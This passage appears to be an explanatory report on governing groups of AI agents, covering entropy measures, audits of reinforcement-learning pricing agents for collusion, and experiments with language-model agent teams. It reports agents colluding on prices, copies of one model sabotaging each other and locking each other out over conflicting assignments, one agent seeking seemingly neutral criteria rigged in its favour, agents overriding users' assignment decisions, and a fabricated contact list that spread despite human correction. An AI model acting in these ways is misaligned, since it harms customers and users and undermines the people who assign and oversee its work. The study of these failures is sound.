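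An observer could predict that the agents would agree but not which option they would choose, because the researchers shuffled the option names to cancel out any preference. Full agreement among a thousand agents leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, compared with 1,000 bits if each agent chose independently between two equally likely options.

Larger groups were less likely to agree in this experiment, whereas in the word game their outcome became more certain. Flint and colleagues point out that agents in this experiment see the whole population, while those in the word game meet in pairs. An operator therefore can't assume that a larger group will be easier or harder to forecast, and has to test at the planned size.

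### Why low entropy is not safety

A group's behavior can be predictable and still harmful, as when it strips the lake of fish every season. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the agreement experiment, gave agents questions on which they had a preference. On one social question, 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always settled on the same answer. When 90% started with the opposite answer, the group kept that answer in nearly every run. The group was stable and easy to forecast, but it held a position that its members would have rejected from an even start. On a question about renewable energy, agents using the same model always returned to their preferred answer.

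Being predictable can also harm the agent itself. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, an agent that shows heads 95% of the time has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and an opponent who notices can win 0.90 per round on average. An agent that picks heads or tails with equal probability has the maximum entropy of 1 bit and can't be exploited. Security robots face the same problem, so Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, compute policies that make a robot's route as unpredictable as possible while it still completes its mission.

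A rule that demands low entropy from every agent would therefore be a mistake. Where agents do best by randomizing, the operator can require them to disclose their next moves to a supervisor but hide those moves from opponents. For example, a patrol robot could file its randomly chosen route with the control room before it sets off.

### A measurement routine

A rule-maker should first decide what it needs to forecast, such as single moves, a daily total or the outcome a group settles on. It can then make four measurements.

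The first is the spread across training seeds. Suppose half of all training runs in the stag hunt end with both agents hunting stag and half with both hunting hare. Each trained pair has an entropy of 0 bits, but before training the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. The developer should train at least ten groups and report the entropy within each run separately from the differences between runs. Rudd-Jones and colleagues measured the spread of learned parameters over eight seeds and found 0.10 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.55 for the stag hunt and 2.35 for matching pennies.

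Next comes sensitivity to small perturbations. The tester repeats the paired runs used before training, now with the trained group, and records the distance d between the two runs in a pair. The growth rate is

λ = (1/t) · ln(d_t / d_0)

A clearly positive λ means detailed forecasts soon fail, but it does not prove chaos. Rudd-Jones and colleagues found a λ of 0.039 during learning in matching pennies, where play mostly cycled. They also used recurrence plots, which mark every pair of times at which the system was in nearly the same state. Long diagonal lines in these plots mean the system repeats whole stretches of behaviour, which makes it easier to forecast. With language models, the tester can make a neutral change to the wording. A tester who can't fix the random numbers should check whether this change makes more difference than repeating the run unchanged.

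The third measurement is the accuracy of a forecaster on data it has not seen. Calculating the entropy rate directly takes too much data for most groups, since five agents with two actions each have 32,768 possible histories over just three steps. A forecaster's loss gives an upper limit on the entropy rate instead. If the forecaster gives probability q to what happens, its loss is the average of −log₂ q, which in the long run can't be lower than the true entropy rate. For the agent that turns left 95% of the time, a forecaster that always gives left a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.42 bits, compared with the true 0.29. The tester should hold out whole runs and conditions, because neighbouring moments in one run are too similar. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) fixed forecasts of a group's average behaviour before running new conditions. The forecasts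 came within one percentage point, although tests of isolated agents predicted the group's behaviour poorly.

Finally, the tester adds an agent or replaces one with its updated version, then reruns the old forecaster without retraining it. If the forecaster's loss rises by more than it normally varies between runs, the earlier results no longer describe the group. The tester should then restore the original group and check whether its behaviour returns to normal. In the follow-up study by De Marzo and colleagues, 35 agents that never changed their answer joined a group of 50 and later left, but the group kept the answer they had pushed it towards. In such a case, the operator has to reset the group to a known earlier state as well as remove the new agent.

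## Auditing pricing agents for collusion

Two pricing agents that keep their prices steady and high are predictable but harm customers. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because costs may have risen or the agents may have learned poor pricing strategies. So an auditor must determine how far prices are above the competitive level and what keeps them there.

### The standard test market

Most research on this problem uses a simulated market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learners set prices at the same moment, and each unit costs 1 to make. A lower price attracts more buyers, but not all of them, and some people buy nothing. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of potential buyers is

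q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁. If the sellers met only once, both would charge 1.473 in equilibrium, which is the competitive price. Their total profit is highest at 1.925, the monopoly price. With only these two prices to choose from, the sellers would face a prisoner's dilemma:

| | 1.925 | 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **1.925** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
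| **1.473** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

At the competitive price 6% of potential buyers buy nothing, and at the monopoly price 27% do.

In the full version, the two agents choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They remember only the last price each charged, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. They choose at random at first and explore less over time. Training ends when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 rounds, which usually takes several hundred thousand rounds or more.

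The collusion index shows where the result lies between competition and monopoly:

index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

An average price of 1.775 gives an index of (1.775 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473) = 0.67. Calvano and colleagues calculated the index from profits instead, and their agents scored about 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. An auditor should never compare price-based scores with profit-based ones, because at the same price of 1.775 each seller earns 0.322, which gives a profit-based score of 0.87.

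### The forced-undercut test

To find out why neither agent cut its price, Calvano and colleagues made one of them do so for a single round, then let both follow their learned policies again. If both charge 1.775 and one cuts to 1.60, its profit in that round rises from 0.322 to 0.353. In the experiment, the other agent responded by lowering its price too, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that had cut its price first lost more in this price war than it had gained from the cut.

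Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish undercutting, much like players who sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Other results supported this conclusion. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future losses mattered less, the profit index fell to 0.16. Agents with no memory, which cannot punish undercutting, made only modest extra profits. After a small forced price cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which would be odd if they were just drifting back to their earlier levels.

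This interpretation matters because economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing each other. High prices that result from poor learning do not meet that definition, even though customers still pay them.

### The 2026 audit of the punishment claim

In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this interpretation. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market, turned off learning, and ran a series of checks:

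1. **Repeat the original test.** The average price index was 0.67. After a forced undercut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices or price cycle. The undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%).
2. **Force a price rise instead.** When one agent raised its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its own in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average. A move that would have helped both sellers set off the same price war as an undercut.
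3. **Start from every state.** In 914 pairs, all 225 states led back to the same prices or cycle. These pairs would return after any disturbance, whatever caused it.
4. **Re-pair the agents.** When agents from different training runs met, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. This is the cross-play test applied to pricing.
5. **Calculate the best deviation.** With the partner's policy fixed, the most profitable plan earned an agent 17.5% more on average than its learned policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response.

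The first and last results are consistent because the forced undercut lasts only one round. The agent then returns to its learned policy, which often leads it into the price war. A seller that planned ahead could choose a better price in every later round too.

The agents also did badly when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with a scripted seller that responded to undercutting with permanent punishment (grim trigger), and 77% of them undercut it within four rounds. The small size of the Q-table did not cause this, because the researchers could write working punishment rules by hand in the same format.

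Of these checks, the test of the best deviation gives the strongest evidence, because a threat that sustains high prices has to make every deviation unprofitable, and the threat here deterred only the simplest ones. The other two checks give weaker evidence. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that 92% of their pairs returned from any state, and they read this as a sign that the agents could restart cooperation after any deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a rule that punishes price rises as well as cuts can also be part of an equilibrium.

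That result is not fully settled. Calvano and colleagues found that about half of their pairs had reached a Nash equilibrium on the path they followed, with an average loss of only 0.2% from imperfect choices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this check considered only a single departure from that path, after which the agent returned to its learned policy. When they trained five more pairs with the original stopping rule, the gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to show whether still longer training would eliminate the gain.

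The audit shows that a price drop followed by a recovery is not enough to prove deterrence. The high prices appeared again, and the audit doesn't refute the finding that a one-round undercut is usually unprofitable. A real competitor would also struggle to find the extra 17.5%, because it wouldn't know its rival's policy and the rival might keep learning.

### Three explanations for high prices

**Reward and punishment** may still explain high prices among more advanced learners. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used neural-network agents that can set any price within a range and learn about nearby prices from each result. They could reach high prices within about 50,000 rounds. In 36% of cases, the rival's response made a one-round deviation unprofitable. In the rest, deviating typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. These were again one-round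 deviations, so the objection to the original test still applies.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso favour the explanation that the agents explore too little. As exploration fades, the agents stop trying price cuts that would be profitable, so their estimates for those prices never improve. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) analyses the same problem in a market with noisy demand, where sellers estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their rivals' prices. If exploration fades, prices can settle at many different levels, depending on chance. If it continues at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive level, although the experiments cost the sellers some revenue.

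Wu and Zeevi also found that a seller who takes rivals' prices into account earns more than one who ignores them, and that prices are competitive once all sellers do so. Deliberately using a naive algorithm is therefore an unreliable way to keep prices high.

**Correlated errors** can mislead agents that cannot punish each other. Suppose two agents happen to switch between prices of 1.925 and 1.473 at the same time. Each earns 0.337 at the high price and 0.223 at the low one, so it learns to favor the high price. Neither gets the 0.368 it would earn by cutting its price alone. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso credit this explanation to Banchio and Mantegazza, who call the effect "spontaneous coupling".

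More than one explanation may apply in the same market, but an auditor who can retrain the agents can partly separate them. If prices stay high when the agents have no memory of past prices, the high prices don't depend on punishment. If prices fall when the agents keep exploring, too little exploration was probably part of the cause. The auditor can also tell the agents after each round what they would have earned at every other price. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a study by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which this extra feedback led agents without memory to set competitive prices.

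### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study covers German petrol stations. According to Frick's summary, average margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly where a station adopted one alone. The contrast matters because software that only predicted demand better should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. The increase took about two years, which would fit gradual learning.

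The timing doesn't fit the original simulations, though. The stations changed prices about once an hour, so a million rounds of Q-learning would take 114 years. Frick's faster agents would need about six years. Companies could train their agents in a simulator first, but the re-pairing results suggest that little of what an agent learns with one partner would carry over to another. The petrol study is therefore fairly good evidence that widespread adoption can raise margins, but weak evidence that the stations' software learned the way the simulated agents did.

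Rental housing raises a different concern because many landlords may use software from the same company. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) cites a study by Calder-Wang and Kim that links shared software to higher rents in US apartment buildings during economic recoveries. Coordination could explain the higher rents, but so could software that responds faster to rising demand.

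Laboratory results on markets that mix people and algorithms also vary. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites two studies in which prices rose as more sellers used AI agents, and another in which prices in mixed markets could be lower than in all-human markets.

### What different kinds of access can reveal

| What the auditor has | Main method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
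| Market data | Regret test | Unknown costs can hide high prices |
| Answers from the trained policies | Strategy graph | Does not show whether prices are high |
| Trained policies and a model of the market | Re-pairing and best deviation | Results may not apply if the agents keep learning |
| The full algorithm and training data | Retraining under changed conditions | Companies may resist disclosure, and the code may show no intent |

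### Regret tests

Regret is how much more a seller could have earned with different prices, if its rivals had still charged what they did. There are two versions:

best-in-hindsight regret = average profit from the best single price − actual average profit

swap regret = average profit after the best set of substitutions − actual average profit

A substitution replaces every instance of one price a seller charged with another price, such as every 1.925 with 1.473. If both sellers always charge 1.925, making this substitution for only one of them raises that seller's profit from 0.337 to 0.368, so the seller's swap regret is at least 0.031 per round. If both always charge 1.473, neither can gain by substituting another price.

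Hartline proposes to call a seller competitive if its swap regret approaches zero. Any seller can meet this standard without its rivals' help, because standard learning algorithms achieve it. An authority can check it without seeing the source code, but may need a lot of data. In one version of the test, the number of rounds required grows with

( k · p_max / (α · r) )²

where k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest price, α is the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price, and r is the regret the authority tolerates. Halving r therefore requires four times as much data, and so does halving α.

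The test can miss high prices if the auditor has to infer the sellers' costs from their behaviour. In the market above, 1.775 would be the competitive price for sellers with a unit cost of about 1.35, so sellers whose true cost is 1 can charge that price and look like honest sellers with higher costs. An innocent seller can also fail the test, because charging too much out of ignorance also produces regret. Failing therefore shows that a seller isn't pricing competitively, but not that it is colluding.

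The choice between the two kinds of regret matters a great deal. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, proved that sellers can keep prices as high as they like with no best-in-hindsight regret. Their construction works like this. Suppose production is free, every buyer has to buy from one of two sellers, and the competitive price is 2. The sellers always charge the same price as each other, which is 10 in 99% of rounds and 1,000 in the other 1%. Each sells to half the buyers and earns an average of

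0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 500 = 9.95

The best single price is about 993, which wins nearly all the buyers in the rare expensive rounds and almost none in the others, earning an average of 9.92. Neither seller has any regret by this measure, although both charge at least five times the competitive price. The high prices do show up as swap regret, because charging 8 whenever the seller now charges 10 would raise its profit in those rounds from 5 to about 7.

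Nisan and Zerah also proved that two sellers in the kind of market Calvano and colleagues used end up close to the competitive price if both learn to avoid prices that have almost always done worse than some other price. Learners with no swap regret avoid such prices, and so do learners that use multiplicative weights.

Q-learners can incur swap regret because they will accept a lower profit now for a higher one later. A rule against swap regret therefore restricts planning ahead, which has legitimate uses. For example, a new shop that sells cheaply for a month to attract regular customers would show regret for that month, because the calculation leaves out the customers who come back later. A regulator would need to exempt such cases, and sellers would have an incentive to claim the exemption when it shouldn't apply.

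### Strategy graphs

An auditor who can query the trained policies can see how the agents would respond to situations that never came up in the market. For each state, the auditor finds the price every agent would charge next and draws an arrow to the resulting state. In the standard market, this produces a graph of 225 states with one arrow from each.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn first studied a version with three prices and nine states, for which all 101 equilibria are known. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine states lead straight to the competitive price. In typical collusive equilibria, play passes through a low-price state before returning to the high price, so nearly every route runs through a single state. This suggested two measures: the number of states whose route passes through the busiest state, and the number of transitions that lead directly to the final prices.

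They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with different discount factors. The first measure correlated at 0.67 with the profit version of the collusion index, and the second at −0.67. In the most collusive pairs, the routes from 223 of 224 states typically passed through the busiest point. The auditor can calculate both measures without knowing costs or demand.

However, a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation in the index, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cut-off for suspicion. They describe the method as a screen that an authority can use to decide where to look more closely. The October audit gives another reason for caution, because a route through low prices doesn't prove that the low prices deter anyone. The method also misses sellers that punish forever. Of the 28 equilibria it classes as competitive, 27 contain a separate high-price outcome that the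 sellers protect with permanent punishment.

Checking every state quickly becomes impractical in larger markets. Five sellers with 15 possible prices each produce 759,375 states, even if they remember only the last round. The auditor can sample states but may miss the ones that matter.

### Testing the full algorithm

An authority that has the full algorithm can repeat the training with other partners, longer memories or more exploration. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and agencies could demand the software and test it in a simulation of the industry, which they could never do with human managers. Reading the code is less useful, because the agents in their study had no instruction to collude and learned their behaviour by trial and error.

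The authority should test the agents both with learning turned off and with learning left on. An agent that prices competitively against an unfamiliar rival in a short test may still learn to keep prices high after months with the same rival.

### The law in late 2026

In many jurisdictions, competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices, but not high prices that sellers reach without communicating. Two companies whose agents separately learn to charge 1.775 may therefore break no law, though agreeing on that price would be illegal. Evidence that the agents punish each other would not necessarily change this, since it is not evidence that the companies agreed.

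Lawmakers have started to address pricing software directly. California and New York enacted laws in 2025, and a federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025 (S.232), was still a proposal as of July 2026 (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026, *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*). The US Justice Department sued RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software, in 2024.

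Hartline and colleagues characterise the two state laws and the Justice Department's proposals as bans on algorithms, and the federal bill as a ban on communication between algorithms, but they are critics who oppose these measures. Each law's scope depends on its definitions, so a company should check the statute before assuming that it permits or forbids agents that learn independently.

Their main objection is that algorithms can't learn well without picking up useful information from each other's behaviour. They illustrate this with a learner that has three actions:

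| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 rounds | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Last 50 rounds | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No single action earns more than 0 in total. A learner with no swap regret must play action 1 throughout the first half, which earns 25. In the second half it can play action 1 at most 25 times before it incurs swap regret for not playing action 3 instead, and it must play action 2 in the remaining rounds. It therefore earns at least 25 − 25 + 25 = 25. It earns more than any fixed action because it adapts to changes in its environment, and Hartline and colleagues prove that the same can happen when the environment is another learner.

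This is a good argument against banning algorithms from reacting to the market at all, but a weaker one against limits on sharing confidential data, because the proof uses specially constructed games and the learners see only their own payoffs. Hartline and colleagues themselves recommend closer scrutiny of shared software vendors and of data flows that combine sensitive information from competitors.

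### Remedies that do not require proof of an agreement

A marketplace sets its own rules, so it can act on high prices without first proving why they occur.

It can **reward low prices**, for instance by showing the cheaper seller first. The October audit gives a rough idea of how large the reward has to be. On average, a forced undercut earned the agent an extra 0.035 in that round but cost it 0.208 afterwards, for a net loss of 0.173. The reward would have to exceed this loss, which is just over half of one round's profit at a price of 1.775. One way to achieve this would be to keep the cheaper seller first for several rounds, so that a rival who matches the price wins back fewer buyers.

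The reward should depend on having a low price, not on cutting the price, or sellers could raise prices just to lower them again. The reward also has no effect on agents that never try a lower price, so the marketplace should introduce it while the agents are still learning, or require some continued exploration.

One option is to **limit shared data**. Hiding prices from competitors makes undercutting harder to punish, but it could backfire. In Wu and Zeevi's study, sellers reached competitive prices when they took their rivals' prices into account. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also describe a study in which agents that remembered only their own last price kept prices high even with unfamiliar partners. A safer target is information that customers can't see, such as a competitor's costs, stock levels or planned prices, particularly when one software company collects it from many sellers.

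Finally, it can **disrupt the pairings** by changing which sellers compete for the same buyers or by making it easier for new ones to enter. Re-pairing almost eliminated high prices among agents that had stopped learning. When Calvano and colleagues let re-paired agents continue to learn, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. In another experiment, a seller entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average, and the index fell to just under 0.60.

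How long a disruption lasts therefore depends on how often the agents change their prices. Agents that need 20,000 rounds to recover would take more than two years if they reprice every hour, but less than six hours if they reprice every second. Disruption alone would be a poor remedy for the faster agents, because the marketplace would have to re-pair them several times a day.

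## Governing groups of language-model agents

Unlike a pricing agent that uses Q-learning, an agent built on a language model keeps adapting after its developer turns learning off. Its parameters may stay the same, but every message, tool result and saved note can change what it does next, so it can pick up a strategy from a competing agent or a mistake from a cooperating one within a single conversation. An auditor who wants repeatable results has to keep the agent's instructions, memory and tools the same, as well as its model.

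Operators of language-model agents often run many copies of one model, and copies in similar situations tend to act alike. Rule-makers can also give these agents rules in ordinary language, as well as enforce rules through software. An instruction such as "ask before making a large purchase" covers cases that nobody listed in advance, but it works only if the agent follows it. A payment system that rejects every purchase above 100 enforces that limit whatever the agent does, but it applies the limit to sensible and foolish purchases alike.

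### Coding teams of up to 80 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how copies of Claude models worked together with little supervision. In one experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic compared five models and three sets of instructions: a general request to form teams, a list of roles, and a hierarchy with one agent as chief executive.

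As teams grew, they merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes into the game. The drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also sharing files. The three sets of instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate is poor evidence that a team is doing useful work.

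Agents work in groups more easily when their tasks don't depend on each other. In another experiment, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (pieces of text), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But the separate agents had been told to search the core code, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The experiment therefore shows the value of letting agents choose where to search, but provides little evidence that talking to each other helped.

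### When copies make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their working copy of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to create anything impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other.

Acting alike is useful when agents need to match, as when they choose which side of the road to drive on, but harmful when they need to spread out. Suppose 30 agents each choose one of 30 files to work on. If they choose at random, they cover about 19 files on average. If they all reason in the same way, they all choose the same file. A list that assigns each agent a different file covers all 30.

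In the job-queue experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on good practice, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate. A limit on requests per agent, enforced by the queue, seems safer, because an agent that breaks a voluntary agreement gets its own jobs through sooner.

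Copies can also collude easily. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Matching alone does not prove collusion, since competing sellers with identical costs may also charge identical prices.

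Similar mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of having several agents check an answer and vote. If each of three agents is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the unanimous vote makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

Using different models only partly prevents agents from making the same mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

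### Hidden information and unreliable sources

A group of agents may also fail to use what its members know. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the better one.

Suppose four agents all know the same three points in favour of option A, and each also knows a different point in favour of B. Each agent sees more points for A, but together they have four for B and only three for A. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other models did so in only 17–36%, worse than a coin toss, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

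The operator should have every agent list its evidence before any agent states a preference. A secret ballot, a standard remedy for conformity, would fail here because each agent would vote for A based on the evidence it had.

Agents can also go wrong by trusting other agents' evidence. In a related test, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could detect the lies by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Telling agents to trust lone dissenters more would help in the group decision but do harm in this test. Under a better rule, agents would ask for the source of each claim and check the claim against other reports.

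### Conflicting assignments

Anthropic also tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. Three copies of the same model had four hours to convert one program, but each was told to use a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work and block each other's access.

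Some conflicts ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent withdrew, or when all three agreed to a truce. Most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, though in some of these runs one agent had locked the others out and later reversed the lockout.

Agents that settle a conflict peacefully may still leave users without what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. In one of these runs, the agent assigned to Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The agents made a decision that belonged to the people who gave them the assignments. An operator should keep a register of assignments to each shared system and require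 agents to stop and ask when two assignments conflict.

### What laboratory groups can show about deployment

These experiments show that certain failures can happen, but not how often they will outside the laboratory. The agents were all Claude models, and many began with identical instructions at the same moment. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. The queue figure comes from a single run, and because model generations differ, the failure rates will soon be out of date.

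However, a company that starts 80 copies of one model with the same prompt is much closer to laboratory conditions. The experiment on conflicting assignments was also motivated by behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use.

Agents built on different models can still share errors. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, might have stopped the error from spreading.

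### A written ban compared with enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with enforced ones. Two language models acted as competing sellers that repeatedly chose how much of each of two goods to produce. In earlier research with this kind of market, sellers had divided it by each concentrating on a different good.

There were three regimes. In the first, the sellers had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts included a fixed text that prohibited collusion and market division. In the third, software enforced a public "governance graph", which lists each seller's possible legal states and the events that move it from one to another:

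1. A detector checks public data for warning signs, such as simultaneous changes in output or one seller dominating a good.
2. If it finds enough evidence, a second program moves the seller from "active" to "warning", then "fined" and, as a last resort, "suspended". It can make only the moves that the graph allows.
3. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
4. A seller can return to "active" after a set time or by competing normally again.
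5. A permanent log records the evidence and every change of state.

The aim is to make collusion unprofitable for a purely selfish agent, which requires

p · S ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from collusion per round, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and S is the expected loss from the sanction. If collusion earns an extra 300 per round and the software's evidence triggers a sanction half the time, S must be at least 600 to offset the gain.

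The study ran each regime 90 times, using three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. It scored market division from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| Average result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-division score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the score by about 1.3 standard deviations, a large effect, and lowered it for all six pairs. The written ban had little effect overall. For two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

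The threat of sanctions was rarely enough by itself. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, imposing 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The operator of a real market would therefore need to keep enforcement running and have the power to collect fines.

### Were the measures built to favour the rule?

The detector and the final score in *Institutional AI* both measure concentration and specialisation. If both sellers cut their output of both goods by a quarter from the competitive level, each would keep the same market shares and product mix, so the score would show no collusion even though buyers would pay more. Lower total profit doesn't show that collusion fell either, because the fines themselves reduce profit.

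The comparison with the written ban was also uneven. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tuned the enforced rules in pilot runs but tested only one wording of the ban. Sellers under the enforced rules also received a notice each round about their status and how to improve it, and this feedback, rather than the fines, may explain some of the effect. A fairer test would tune both kinds of rules, include a condition with notices but no fines, and compare the prices buyers pay. The study is good evidence that enforcement can change the behaviour it targets, but weak evidence that written rules can't work, especially with newer models.

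The problem is more serious in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, the study of influence on networks of 80 agents. These agents are not language models. A formula makes each one more likely to cooperate as its exposure to persuasive messages increases. Another formula defines their autonomy as

1 − 0.18 × average of (exposure × susceptibility)

The proposed system reduces each dose of exposure by 30% and makes exposure fade faster, so it raises autonomy almost by definition. The final score multiplies cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness. The results look different if one multiplies only the first two:

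| System | Cooperation | Autonomy | Cooperation × autonomy | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.757 | 0.645 |
| Simple filter | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.770 | 0.733 |
| Proposed system | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.758 | 0.741 |

The simple filter does best on the shorter measure, and the proposed system is about level with using no filter. The proposed system leads the simple filter slightly on the full score, but that lead was not statistically significant when the test was repeated with five random seeds.

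The language model consistently proposed moral appeals with factual claims. The manipulation came from fear-based messages that the experimenters had added to the list and the unfiltered system picked. The outcome with the most cooperation need not be the best, as cartels show, but this study's ranking depends heavily on how it defines "best".

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, avoided this problem by scoring groups on existing sets of office and web tasks, which don't favour any particular structure. They modelled seven structures on historical governments. The table gives the average scores of three of them, in per cent, on 23 tasks. In the Tang Chinese structure, a reviewer can send plans back for revision. The Mongol structure passes work along a chain of specialists, and the Edo Japanese structure divides it among agents that work in parallel.

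| Structure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Tang | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Mongol | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Edo | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |

Each model did best with a different structure. The Tang structure was the best for MiniMax, but with Gemini it scored less than half as much as a single agent. With Kimi, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval. A review loop therefore needs a cap on rejections, after which a person decides.

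The size of these effects is uncertain. Fei and colleagues report a gap of 57 percentage points between the best and worst institution for MiniMax, but the lowest score belongs to the single agent, and the gap among the seven institutions is 45 points. On a second set of 104 longer tasks, all the gaps shrank to 8 to 12 points. Each combination had only one full run per set of tasks. An operator should therefore test a few structures with its own model and tasks, and include a single agent in the comparison. It should test for harm separately, because these scores measure only task completion.

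### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Suppose a company lets each of its 20 purchasing agents spend up to 10,000 without approval. Together, the agents can spend 200,000 on the same day without any of them breaking the rule. Similarly, one agent may reveal that a customer visited a certain clinic, and another that the clinic treats only one disease. The two statements together reveal the customer's diagnosis, although neither does alone.

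In both cases, the agents break a limit that applies to the group, so no test of a single agent can find the problem. Interaction can also change what each agent does, as it did when the coding agents discovered their rivals. An agent that passes a safety test alone may therefore behave differently among other agents.

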